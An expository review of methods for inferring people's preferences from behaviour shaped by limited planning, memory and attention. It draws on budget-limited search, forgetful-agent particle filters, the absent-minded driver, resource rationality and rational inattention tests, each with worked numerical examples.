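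Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The five agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The learner recovered these budgets almost perfectly, but a softmax learner's noise estimates did not distinguish the agents. The budget model also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, against 20% for softmax and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps deep.

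These results are less impressive for preferences than for budgets. The learner had the exact search procedure that generated the moves, including the agents' formula for judging how promising a position was. The rival models seem to have done worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, so the size of the learner's advantage over them is hard to interpret. The learner did not know the exits' rewards, but the paper doesn't report how well it recovered them, only how well it recovered the budgets. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from mistaken rewards, but some may have been unavoidable because the agents chose partly at random.

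The second test used nearly 47,000 rounds of a game between real people. A speaker sees three colours and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. "Purple" would normally do for a purple patch, but if there is a second purple patch, a thoughtful speaker may call the target "blue". The budget here is the number of times the speaker reasons through how a listener would interpret the word and how a speaker would allow for that.

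The inferred budgets made sense. The weakest pairs of players seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about each other. When the researchers sorted rounds by difficulty, they found such reasoning only in the hardest ones.

This test is the most relevant of the three to inferring what someone wants, because real people had a goal that the researchers knew. The budget model identified the target colour 84.0% of the time when it estimated budgets by skill, and softmax 83.9%. When they estimated by difficulty, the budget model scored 82.7% and softmax 83.5%. A model that took every description literally scored 83.3%. Modelling the limit therefore did little to help identify the goal, probably because a literal reading was usually enough to tell three colours apart.

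In the third test, Jacob and colleagues modelled chess players as using Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that many chess and Go programs use to explore promising lines of play. They trained its estimates of which moves and positions are good on about six million moves from human games, then estimated budgets from a smaller set that included information about the players. Budgets rose with a player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as we would expect if they measure how much players think.

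The budget model predicted 44.2% of moves when it grouped players by rating. The best existing method, which varies how much a player relies on first impressions but not how long they search, predicted 43.8%. The difference is about 50 moves in a test set of 12,000. The chess test also doesn't show whether the model can infer preferences, since the model assumes that every player wants to win.

### Goals behind plans that fail

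A limited planner may not reach their goal. Jacob and colleagues note that children as young as 18 months can tell what someone was trying to do from a failed attempt. A learner that assumes good planning struggles to do this, because it treats the result as evidence of what the person intended.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer the goals of people who plan as far as a limited search allows, act on that partial plan and then plan again. The learner updates its estimate of the goal after every action instead of waiting for the end. Suppose a cook with one egg wants to make either a cake, which needs the egg, or buns, which need it only for a glaze. If the cook makes a glaze with the egg, the learner can judge buns more likely before any baking starts.

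Suppose a cook starts with the glaze. Someone who wants buns would do this 90% of the time, and someone who wants a cake and plans the whole recipe would do it only 2% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds and assumes full planning will think buns are 45 times as likely as a cake. But if half of all cooks plan one stage at a time, and such a cook would start a cake with the glaze 80% of the time, someone who wants a cake would start with the glaze 41% of the time. The odds in favour of buns are then only about 2 to 1.

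Next the cook takes out a cake tin. A short-sighted cook who has not yet noticed the problem would do this 60% of the time. Anyone else would do it 5% of the time, including a full planner who wanted a cake, since they would know they could no longer make one. The observer that allows for limited planning now favours the cake by more than 5 to 1 and could offer to fetch another egg. The other observer still thinks buns are 45 times as likely, because the tin has a 5% probability under both explanations it considers.

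Such a learner needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the cook searches for a plan. If the list did not include cake, the learner would have to treat the tin as noise.

### When the learner assumes the wrong planner

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. The obvious explanation is that the student underestimated how long the paper would take, but they could also have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who treats mistakes as random noise has no reason to prefer either explanation. The observer can correct for the mistake only by already knowing that people usually underestimate how long a task will take.

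Each method in this section depends on such knowledge and goes wrong when the knowledge is wrong. In the five-night example, suppose the person tries Y on the first night. An observer who assumes one-night planning concludes that v is more than 1.2. But if the person planned for all five nights, v could be as low as 0.73. Wrongly assuming that someone is short-sighted can therefore be as misleading as wrongly assuming that they plan ahead.

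Considering both planners reduces this risk but does not remove it. A full planner who would find Y mediocre even at its best (v = 0.5) also chooses X on all five nights, and the learner will still assign a probability above one half to their being short-sighted. A service that acted on this inference might keep recommending Y to someone who had already considered it and rejected it. An impossibility theorem gives reason to doubt that more choices could ever settle such cases.

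The details of the search matter too. If a learner assumes that people in a maze examine the nearest exits first, when they actually start with exits they have used before, it will infer from their neglect of a nearby exit that the exit has a low reward. Chan and colleagues' simulations are somewhat reassuring, because in many of them a learner that assumed roughly the right flaw did better than one that assumed softmax. But the flaws they simulated were all in planning or judgement, and the simulated people knew what their options were.

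Suppose the person in the five-night example would love Y, with v = 2, but has not thought of it since a friend mentioned it last month, so they choose X every night. A full planner with v above 0.72 would have tried Y, and so would a one-night planner with v above 1.2. A learner that allows for any length of planning window, but not for forgetting, will therefore rule out any v above 1.2.

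## Simulating forgetting in order to infer preferences

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a user who keeps forgetting a password and has to reset it. A learner that assumes perfect memory would infer that the user wants to reset it. Steinhardt and Evans think the usual models of hidden information would struggle with such a user, because people forget some strings of characters and not others.

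The learner can reach the false conclusion quickly. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the person only wants to log in. It assumes that such a person would reset a password by accident 2% of the time, and that someone who wanted a new password would reset it 90% of the time. After three resets, the odds are about 920 to 1 that the person wants new passwords. If the learner instead assumed that the person forgets the password half the time and then always resets it, three resets would raise the probability that they want new passwords from 1% to only about 5%.

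### Why standard models assume perfect memory

Researchers usually model hidden information with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. After taking an action a and seeing something new, o, the person updates their belief about the hidden state s:

new belief(s) ∝ P(o | s) · Σ P(s | s′, a) · old belief(s′)

The sum covers every state s′ the world could have been in before. The new belief incorporates the old one, so the person keeps everything they have learned. A user who has just chosen a password is certain of it, and stays certain until something changes the password. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves a general version of this. Under its assumptions, a learner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule never forgets, even if it keeps only its current belief and no record of what it saw, but a learner that updates approximately may forget.

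Systems that infer goals from actions often build on the same models. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers a person's goal and beliefs together, and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) does the same when each belief builds on the previous one. Both can represent someone who looks for the milk in the wrong place because they never saw where it went, but neither has a separate term for someone who forgot where they put it.

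### Beliefs based on a faulty memory

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person whose beliefs depend on a faulty memory of what they have seen. In their example, someone looks for a misplaced phone in seemingly irrelevant places because their memory of last using it has faded.

In the model, the person's memory h̃ of everything they have seen and done changes at random after each step:

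h̃_t ~ f_θ(h̃_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

The process f adds the latest observation and action, and may alter older ones. The parameter θ sets how forgetful the person is.

The person then applies Bayes' rule to the observations in memory, treating them all as genuine. Old memories may have changed since the last step, so the model has to recalculate the belief from the whole remembered history at each step. Someone who forgets leaving the phone in the kitchen also loses any conclusion they had drawn from that memory.

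Finally, the person chooses an action by softmax:

P(a) ∝ exp(τ · Q(b̃, a; θ))

Here b̃ is the belief based on the faulty memory, and τ has the same role as α did earlier. Q is the long-run value of the action to someone with that belief and that degree of forgetfulness. Apart from softmax noise, the person makes the best choice given their belief, so the systematic mistakes come from memory.

### Tracking memory and forgetting together

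The learner sees what the person sees and does, but not what they remember or how forgetful they are. Any observation could have faded at any step, so there are soon too many possible memories to check. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a nested particle filter. A particle is a guess about something hidden, weighted by how well it has explained the person's actions so far. The outer particles are guesses at the forgetting rate. Each has its own inner particles, which are guesses at what someone with that rate now remembers.

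When the person acts, the filter first fades each imagined memory at the rate its outer particle specifies. It then computes the belief each memory would produce and the probability of the action given that belief. It multiplies each memory's weight by this probability, and each forgetting rate's weight by the average probability across its memories.

Suppose someone looks up a room number, walks down the corridor and then turns back towards the noticeboard. The learner starts with two equally likely forgetting rates, 0.2 and 0.7, and simulates ten memories for each. The room number is missing from two of the ten memories at the lower rate and seven of the ten at the higher rate. Someone who had forgotten the number would turn back 80% of the time, and someone who remembered it 5% of the time. Averaged over the simulated memories, the probability of turning back is 0.20 at the lower rate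 and 0.575 at the higher one, so seeing the person turn back raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 74%. The filter also puts a 93% probability on the person having forgotten the number, which an assistant would need to know to help them at that moment.

### What forgetful users did in a maze

Zhu and colleagues tested the model on a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. A simulated user starts in a hallway and can see only the squares nearby. A room below contains an object, such as a ball, and the user earns a reward for going to whichever of the two arms at the top contains the matching object. The reward shrinks the longer the user takes, and the wrong arm earns nothing. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of turning into a default value, in effect a blank.

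The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a simulated user for each of 11 forgetting rates from 0 to 1. At a rate of 0, the user took one step down, saw the object and went straight to the correct arm. At a rate of 0.4, it looked at the object extra times before leaving. At a rate of 0.7, it forgot the object before reaching the turn and went back to check. At a rate of 1, it turned at random without looking.

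The extra sightings help because each one is forgotten independently. At a forgetting rate of 0.4, a sighting has a 36% chance of surviving two rounds of forgetting before the turn. If the user had also seen the object on each of the two steps before that sighting, the chance that at least one sighting survives would be 56%.

All of these users want the same thing, but an observer who assumed perfect memory could think they have different tastes. The user who lingers and the one who returns seem to like the room with the ball, and the one who turns at random seems not to care which arm it reaches.

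The learner estimated the forgetting rate accurately. Before any observations, the average error would be 0.27, because the learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 whatever the true rate. After 100 steps, spread over several runs through the maze, the average error was 0.0087. By step 45, the error was already 90% lower than after the first step. In one example with a true rate of 0.4, the learner could not tell for a while whether the rate was 0.4 or 0.6, because users with those rates can behave alike.

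The true rate was always one of 11 values, and the learner knew all 11 and how a user with each would behave. The small final error therefore means that the learner almost always picked the right value from the list, not that it could measure a real person's forgetting to within 0.01.

### Reminders and advice

The researchers also trained an assistant that used these estimates. It was given the correct arm but had to infer the user's memory and forgetting rate. It could do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one.

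The assistant rarely intervened when the forgetting rate was 0.3 or below. Between 0.4 and 0.8 it gave many more reminders and recommendations. At 0.9 and above it relied more on recommendations, because the user would probably forget a reminder immediately. It tended to help just before the turn, when forgetting mattered most.

These results show that the assistant adapted its help to the user, but they don't show how people would respond to that help. The simulated users always believed a reminder and followed a recommendation whenever they were unsure enough about what to do, whereas a real user might ignore both.

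The difference between the two kinds of help matters more when the assistant doesn't know what the user wants. It has to know which restaurant a diner prefers in order to recommend one, but it can remind them of a restaurant if it only suspects they have forgotten it, and the diner can then choose. The T-maze assistant didn't have this problem because it knew the user's goal.

### From forgetting rates to goals

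The learner in these experiments was also given the goal, and inferred only how much the user forgot. To infer both, each of its outer particles would have to combine a forgetting rate with a reward function. The learner would also have to predict how a user with each combination would behave. With 11 forgetting rates and 100 candidate reward functions, that requires training 1,100 simulated users instead of 11.

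The person's behaviour also has to differ between the pairs. A user who turns at random without looking might have no memory or might not care which arm they reach, and more random turns would not show which. A user who goes back to look and then chooses the matching arm probably both forgets and cares. Similarly, someone who has forgotten a password will often try a few wrong ones before resetting it, which someone who just wants a new password has no reason to do.

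The learner would also need a realistic model of memory. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is probably too simple, and that their user and learner both know exactly how the maze works. Their users also forget at a constant rate, though forgetting may depend on how a person approaches a task. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) simulates people estimating the average height of two bars in a chart. In the simulation, fading memory affects a careful reader, who judges one bar at a time and has to remember the first, more than a reader who takes in both at a glance. This suggests that someone who thinks harder about a decision may have more to forget, though the simulation still needs testing against human data.

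Several economists have tried to separate preferences from forgetting in simpler settings. *Stochastic Choice with Limited Memory* (Yegane, 2022) models a person who sees options one at a time and always in the same order. Each new option may make them forget earlier ones, and they choose the best of those they still remember.

Suppose someone prefers restaurant A to B and B to C, and hears about whichever ones are open in that order. Each time they hear about another restaurant, they have a 0.4 probability of still remembering A and a 0.5 probability of still remembering B. If only A and one other restaurant are open, they go to A 40% of the time. If all three are open, they have to remember A after hearing about two more restaurants, so they go there only 16% of the time. A softmax learner that matched the choices between pairs would predict 25%, so the lower rate is evidence of forgetting.

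Yegane proves that with enough choices from every possible set of options, an observer can recover both the preferences and the recall rates, except for the order of the two least preferred options. But the proof requires the person to choose each available option at least some of the time. In this model, that happens only if they see the options from best to worst. If a better option came after a worse one, the person would remember the better one and always choose it when only those two were available. Preferences can therefore be separated from forgetting in principle, but real options rarely arrive in that order.

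*Role of Forgetting in Memory-Based Choice Decisions* (Mehta, Rajiv and Srinivasan, 2004) fits a model of forgetting to records of people buying liquid detergent. In the model, shoppers recall their earlier opinions of a brand imprecisely, and they forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Purchase records don't show what shoppers remembered, however, so even a good fit can't confirm that the model has correctly separated the effects of memory from those of taste.

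*Inverse Online Learning* (2022) represents memory as a hidden list of numbers and trains a neural network to learn from behaviour how those numbers change. It therefore doesn't have to specify how people forget or assume that they are perfect Bayesians. However, the numbers that best predict someone's actions may not match what the person remembers.

Experiments give some evidence that models of recall can describe real choices. Medical Xpress (2021) reports a study in which a model combining recall with preferences accurately predicted how often people failed to choose the option they preferred. But inferring preferences from choices is harder than predicting choices. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2025) shows that people who rely on a random part of their past experience can choose just like people whose tastes vary at random.

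### The absent-minded driver

A learner that simulates forgetting must also make assumptions about how a forgetful person plans. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) uses the example of an absent-minded driver to show why this is difficult.

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this in advance.

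His plan has to treat both exits the same way. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when 4 − 6p = 0. He should therefore continue with probability 2/3, which gives him an average of 4/3.

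With this plan, he spends 4/9 of his nights at the motel, 3/9 in the dangerous area and 2/9 at home. A learner that assumes perfect recall and treats each night as a choice among three destinations will rank home last. If the learner instead applies softmax at each exit separately, it will rank home above the dangerous area but below the motel, because the driver passes the exit for home two-thirds of the times he reaches it.

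The driver is right to choose at random. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that choosing at random can beat every fixed plan only when a person may face the same decision twice without knowing whether they have faced it before. A learner that knows about the forgetting can use the randomness to infer the driver's preferences. Suppose it knows the values of the dangerous area and the motel, but not the value x of home. If x is more than 2, the best plan is to continue with probability x / (2(x − 1)). If the driver continues two-thirds of the time, the learner can infer that x is 4.

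This inference assumes that the driver sticks to his plan from the bar. Suppose he reconsiders when he reaches an exit. Under his original plan, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so there is a 60% chance that he is at the first. If he now chooses a new probability for the rest of the drive, his best choice is to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. His preferences have not changed, and he always knew he would reach an exit, yet he wants to change his plan. Rubinstein (1998) calculates in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* that the only probability of continuing he would not want to revise in this way is 4/9.

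*The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to Piccione and Rubinstein, argues that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but that there is no inconsistency. The conflict disappears if the driver at an exit controls only that decision and assumes he will follow the original plan at the other exit. Turning off is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so its overall average is also 1.6. He therefore has no reason to abandon his plan.

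Rubinstein doubts that this settles the matter, because people can often control their later decisions too. In his example, someone chooses a password, L or R, and has to enter it again later without remembering which one they chose. Entering R both times is worth 2, entering L both times is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth nothing. Someone who can plan both steps will use R. But someone who controls only the present choice, and expects to enter L later, should choose L now. An observer who thinks people decide in this second way can't tell from repeated use of L which password the person prefers.

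The disagreement also affects what a learner should infer about the driver. Someone who reconsiders at every exit, and expects to keep to the new plan, would continue with probability x / (3(x − 1)). A learner that assumes the driver reasons this way, and sees him continue two-thirds of the time, will conclude that home is worth 2 to him, half its true value.

### People who know that they forget

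The driver in the bar knows that he is absent-minded. Suppose instead that he expects to remember passing the first exit. He plans to continue there and turn off at the second. When he gets to the second exit, he has no memory of the first, so he assumes he is at the first, drives on, and ends up at the motel every night.

If a learner assumes that the driver has perfect recall, it will infer that the motel is his favourite destination. If it assumes instead that he knows he forgets, it will infer that home is worth at most 2 to him, since otherwise he would sometimes turn off. Both inferences could be badly wrong, because he would behave the same way if home were worth 1,000. Even a learner that correctly assumes the driver is unaware of his forgetting can't tell whether he prefers home or the motel, because a driver who wanted to reach the motel would take the same route.

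People who know they forget may change their behaviour to compensate. In another of Rubinstein's examples, a driver can take a short, unmarked road or a longer route that requires no further decisions. He knows he will lose track of where he is on the short road, so he may sensibly choose the long one. A learner that assumes perfect memory might wrongly conclude that he prefers longer drives.

The simulated users in the T-maze learned how to behave while their memories were fading, so they also plan for their own forgetting. This is why the user with a forgetting rate of 0.4 collects extra sightings. A user who expected to remember everything would look once and leave. If it later found its memory blank, it might go back to check, as the user with a rate of 0.7 does. Rechecking is therefore evidence that a user forgets, while collecting extra sightings is evidence that it expects to forget.

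At a rate of 1, awareness makes an even greater difference. The trained user has learned that looking is useless, so it guesses. An unaware user would keep looking at the object, always expecting to remember it the next time. A learner that assumed users were unaware would have trouble explaining why the trained user never looks, and might infer that the user doesn't care about the reward.

Unlike many real people, the T-maze users also know when they have forgotten something, because their memory is blank. Someone who misremembers a ball as a cube would go confidently to the wrong arm without thinking to check. Zhu and colleagues' general model allows for false memories, but their experiments include only missing ones.

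People tend to overrate their own memory, so a learner needs to estimate how much a person expects to forget, rather than assume they are fully aware of their forgetting or unaware of it. This adds a third unknown to the person's goal and how much they actually forget. But people who expect to forget can also leave evidence of their goals that a record of final choices omits. Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow their driver to use notes or other aids, but real people write things down. Someone who sticks a password to their monitor probably wants to log in, even if they have often reset it.

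## Deriving mistakes from the best use of limits, or learning them from data

A researcher who simulates a short-sighted or forgetful person has to decide in advance how that person's planning or memory is limited, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong estimate of their preferences. One way to avoid specifying the mistakes by hand is to work out which ones people would make if they used their limited memory and computation as well as possible. Another is to train a flexible model to learn the pattern of mistakes from people's behaviour.

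### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths propose that people use the mental procedure with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of thinking. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes this as

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where π is a procedure for making decisions, U is the average utility of the choices it leads to and C is the cost of running it. The cost comes from time, energy and memory that the person could have used for something else. A person is resource-rational to the extent that V is high compared with the other procedures their brain could run.

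Icard illustrates the idea with a mail-sorting machine that Russell and Subramanian analysed. The machine has several programs for reading handwritten postcodes, and the more accurate ones take longer. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has finished with the last one. If the time between letters is known in advance, the machine should run the most accurate program that fits. If letters arrive unpredictably, it can do better by running several faster programs, from least to most accurate, so that an early answer is available and can be improved if there is time. Someone who saw the misread postcodes but didn't know about the time pressure might conclude that the machine's designer cared little about accuracy.

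### When to stop thinking

The same trade-off may explain anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on people's estimates. Icard describes an account by Lieder and colleagues in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust it step by step towards something more plausible. More steps make the estimate more accurate, but each one takes time, so people stop early and their estimates stay too close to the starting number.

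Suppose a dinner is worth $60 to someone, but they have to think to work this out. They have just seen a price of $100, so they start there, and each step of thought halves the remaining error. If each step is as bad for them as a $6 error, the total loss is $40 with no thought, $26 after one step, $22 after two and $23 after three, so they should stop after two steps and value the dinner at $70. If they are in a hurry, and each step is as bad as a $15 error, they should stop after one step and value it at $80.

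Someone with the same tastes who had just seen a price of $20 would stop at $50. A learner that took both valuations at face value would infer a $20 difference in their tastes.

Knowing when it is worth stopping can help a learner recover the true value. Suppose a person starts at $100 and ends at $70, and each step halves the remaining distance to the true value. They may have taken one step towards $40, two towards $60 or three towards about $66. A learner that can assume any number of steps cannot tell which. If it knows that taking a step is as bad as an error of $6, only $60 fits, because someone heading for $40 would have gained from a second step and someone heading for $66 would not have found the third worth taking.

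This calculation would itself take effort, and a person who had to work out how much to think before every decision would never get started. Icard answers that the formula is a standard for judging people from the outside, so they don't have to calculate it themselves. Evolution or experience may have given them habits that score well. Critics reply that finding the best procedure is often as hard as solving the original problem, so evolution may not have produced it.

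### A habit that saves attention

People can also save effort by ignoring differences between situations. Icard describes a model by Lai and Gershman, called policy compression, in which the cost of a procedure depends on how closely the person's actions track their circumstances. The best policy then satisfies

P(a | s) ∝ P(a) · exp(β · Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in situation s, and β is higher when tracking the situation costs less. P(a) is how often the person takes the action overall. Ortega and Braun's formula has the same form, but there the default probabilities can come from anywhere. Here they have to match the person's own average behaviour, so a common action becomes more likely even when it is wrong for the occasion.

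Suppose that on four evenings out of five, restaurant A is worth 2 to a diner and restaurant B is worth 1. On the fifth, A is crowded and the values are reversed. With β = 2, the diner's best policy is to choose A on 98% of ordinary evenings and 53% of crowded ones. A softmax learner with α = 2, fitted only to the crowded evenings, would infer that the diner slightly prefers A, although B is worth 1 more on those evenings. With β = 1, the best policy is to go to A every evening without checking whether it is crowded.

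Icard reports that the model accounts for several patterns in people's response times and repeated choices. People also simplified their behaviour more when they had more to keep in mind, as the model predicts. This kind of derivation helps a preference learner by predicting where mistakes will occur. The diner errs mostly on unusual evenings, so their choices on ordinary evenings are better evidence of what they like.

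### How close people come to the best procedure

A reading study by Lewis and colleagues, which Icard also describes, is a stricter test because it derived the important quantities instead of fitting them to the data. People looked along a row of letter strings and decided whether all were words. The model had two thresholds, one for how much evidence to gather before moving on to the next string and one for how much before answering. The researchers took the delays in the eyes and hands from earlier work, then calculated the thresholds that would earn the most.

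They did this for three payment schemes that rewarded speed and accuracy differently. People's behaviour, including how long they looked at each word, resembled the best procedure under all three. Versions of the model without the physical delays fitted worse, which suggests that these limits helped explain the behaviour. But the experimenters had set the payments, so the study shows that a known goal and known limits can predict behaviour, which is easier than inferring an unknown goal.

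*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway et al., 2022) provides the closest evidence on planning. The researchers derived the best planning strategies for a person who incurs a penalty for each step of planning, then compared them with people's behavior in a task that used mouse movements to track which outcomes they considered. People adapted their strategies to the problem much as the model did, and no single rule of thumb matched their behavior as well. They also departed from the model systematically, which the researchers think may reflect limits it left out. A learner that assumed resource-rational planning would wrongly attribute those departures to people's preferences.

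### Whether a cost can excuse any behaviour

Almost any behaviour can look like the best use of limited resources if an analyst is free to choose how bad each step of thought is for the person. For example, if each step is as bad as a $20 error, the $70 valuation of the dinner is the best response for someone to whom the dinner is worth $40. If each step is only as bad as a $3 error, the same valuation is the best response for someone to whom it is worth $66. A learner that assumes only that people are resource-rational cannot tell which of these is right.

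Icard calls this risk of triviality the most formidable challenge to any method based on optimality. He replies that the analyst should have independent reasons for the assumed goal, procedures and costs, and that the resulting predictions should be specific enough to be proved wrong. The reading study meets this standard better than the anchoring account, in which several quantities, including the cost of each step, were fitted to the data.

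Watching the same person in several situations can also limit the analyst's freedom. Suppose the person who gave a valuation of $70 after seeing a price of $100 gives one of $50 after seeing a price of $20. The second valuation fits a true value of $80, $60 or about $54, depending on the number of steps. Only $60 also fits the first valuation. The learner can therefore infer the true value without knowing in advance how bad a step is compared with an error, and can also infer that a step is about as bad as an error of between $5 and $10. Both inferences still depend on each step halving the error.

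Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, objects to such assumptions. Researchers usually start by assuming how people represent a problem, then ask how someone with limited resources would best approximate the ideal solution. Davis accepts that this approach has explained many apparent biases, such as anchoring and giving too much weight to unlikely events with extreme consequences. But people may also choose how to represent a problem, and a representation that makes one task easy can make another hard. For some problems, even an approximate answer takes too much computation, and a simple shortcut can do better than an approximation that uses the same resources.

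This means that two people with equally good memories could make different mistakes. Someone who thinks of restaurants by neighbourhood might overlook a distant one they love, while someone who thinks of them by cuisine would overlook something else. A preference learner that derived both people's mistakes from the same representation would misjudge at least one person.

### Testing for costly attention

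Economists can test whether a person makes the best use of limited attention without assuming a particular cost function. In models of rational inattention, a person first decides how carefully to look into a question, given the cost of doing so, and then does what seems best given what they found. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains a test of this by Caplin and Dean. The analyst sees the true situation and what the person does, but not what the person saw. The test needs observations of the person in at least two settings with different rewards, because any behaviour in a single setting is consistent with some cost of attention.

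Suppose one of a commuter's two routes is blocked each day, and it is equally likely to be either. The commuter can check the traffic before leaving. They take the clear route on 70% of ordinary days and on 85% of days when they have a flight to catch. Let u be the value of taking the clear route on an ordinary day and U its value on a flight day. Taking the blocked route is worth 0.

The test has two conditions. The first, No Improving Action Switches, is that the commuter could not do better by acting differently on the information they have. When they take the northern route, for example, that route must be the better choice on average, given everything their choice reveals. The commuter passes, because whichever route they take is more likely to be clear than the other.

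The second condition, called No Improving Attention Cycles, is that the commuter could not gain by swapping the attention they pay in different settings. If they checked as carefully on ordinary days as they now do on flight days, and the reverse, their total cost of checking would stay the same. The swap must therefore not increase their total reward:

0.70u + 0.85U ≥ 0.85u + 0.70U

This simplifies to U ≥ u, so the commuter passes if the clear route matters at least as much on flight days.

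The test partly answers the triviality objection, because some behaviour fails it whatever the cost of attention. Suppose the commuter takes the clear route more often on ordinary days, even though the analyst knows it is worth more on flight days. No cost of attention can make this the best policy if a given amount of checking costs the same in both settings. An analyst who let the cost vary freely between settings could still explain the behaviour, for example by supposing that packing for a flight makes it harder to concentrate.

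Choices that pass the test also put limits on the effort of the extra checking, measured in the same units as the value of the clear route. The extra checking on flight days raises the commuter's chance of taking the clear route by 15 percentage points. The effort must be no more than 0.15U, or they wouldn't do the extra checking on flight days, and at least 0.15u, or they would do it every day. If the clear route is worth 1 on ordinary days and 3 on flight days, the effort is between 0.15 and 0.45, and every value in that range explains the choices equally well.

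The analyst learns much less from the test if they know neither the rewards nor the cost of attention. A person who doesn't care which route they take, and for whom attention has no cost, passes the test whatever they choose. Krishnamurthy suggests ruling out this trivial explanation by requiring the conditions to hold by some minimum margin. But the analyst has to choose the margin, and many combinations of rewards and costs will still satisfy the conditions.

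A measure of effort can narrow them down. Krishnamurthy shows that the same test applies to people who gather evidence until they are ready to decide, and that an analyst who knows how long they take on average can measure their effort in time. Suppose the commuter checks the traffic for 4 minutes on ordinary days and 7 minutes on flight days. The extra 3 minutes raise the chance of taking the clear route by 15 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if taking that route is worth at least 20 minutes of checking (3 / 0.15). Taking it must therefore be worth at least that much on flight days and at most that much on ordinary days. The analyst can learn this without assuming that the commuter decides perfectly.

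Real data can satisfy the first condition quite easily. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) applies it to an experiment in which people had to match their action to a hidden state, and finds that the combined data pass. In that experiment, passing requires only that people took each action more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Passing therefore shows that they used what they learned sensibly, but not that they chose the best amount to learn.

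### Separating one limit from another

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) takes a more detailed approach, which requires stronger assumptions about how the person decides. Its model penalises three kinds of information processing: choosing actions that differ from a default, such as a clinical guideline; departing from a neutral view of how the world works; and changing beliefs as evidence arrives. The investigator chooses which quantities to fix in advance, and the method estimates the others from behaviour.

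They tested it on simulated doctors who had to decide whether a patient had a disease. Each test cost 1 and was 70% accurate. A correct diagnosis earned 10 and a wrong one lost 36. At the start, the patient was equally likely to be healthy or ill, so two positive tests made illness 84% likely and three made it 93% likely. A doctor without biases waited for three positive tests before diagnosing the disease.

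Two biased doctors made the diagnosis after only two positive tests. One was too optimistic about how much each test revealed, and the other judged the tests correctly but needed too little evidence to reach a decision. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, applied first, assumed that both doctors reasoned perfectly and had unusual values. It estimated that the first doctor considered a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good, and the second 2.6 times. The true figure for both was 3.6. The standard method therefore made both biases look like the same lack of concern about errors, while the new method distinguished them.

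The distinction matters to anyone trying to help, because showing the first doctor how unreliable the tests are might correct the mistake, but the second doctor already knows. A system that trusted the standard estimate would do worse than either, because it would adopt the doctors' apparent indifference and diagnose patients too early.

In these experiments, however, the investigators gave the new method the true rewards, and it inferred only the limits. A doctor who really thought a wrong diagnosis was only 2.7 times as bad would also diagnose early. An investigator who had fixed the figure at 3.6 would probably report a bias the doctor didn't have. The framework allows an investigator to infer rewards and limits together, but Jarrett and colleagues leave open when the data would be enough to identify both.

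The same problem affects their study of real doctors, which used records of 1,737 patients from an Alzheimer's research project. Every six months, the doctors decided whether to order a brain scan. According to the method, they were less optimistic about patients over 75, women and people with a genetic risk factor for the disease. The researchers note that this fits medical knowledge about who is at risk. But they chose the cost of a scan and the value of a confident diagnosis themselves. If doctors value an early diagnosis more for patients at higher risk, that difference in values could have been misread as a difference in optimism. Jarrett and colleagues say they describe doctors as if they reasoned this way, and make no claim about how doctors actually think.

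### Learning how a person plans

All of these methods rely on a researcher's theory of what limits people. Shah and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*, tried to learn the person's way of planning from data instead. Their neural network takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts how the person will move. If the rewards are known, the learner can adjust the network until its predictions match the person's moves. The learner can then hold the network fixed and look for the rewards that best explain the person's moves on a new map.

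Behaviour alone does not determine both the network and the rewards, so the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that the person plans the same way across many tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the rewards in some of those tasks or that the person plans nearly perfectly. In the second case, the network starts as a good planner and training then changes it.

In the forgotten restaurant example, suppose a learner knows that a diner values A at 2 and B at 1, and sees them go to A on 35% of evenings. It can learn that this diner chooses a restaurant they prefer by one unit 35% of the time. If the diner later chooses another restaurant, C, over B on 35% of evenings, the learner will correctly infer that they prefer C by one unit, provided they forget C as often as A. But if they walk past C every day and never forget it, the same 35% means that they like B more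 than C. The learner would still infer that they prefer C, because it assumes the diner chooses the same way in both cases.

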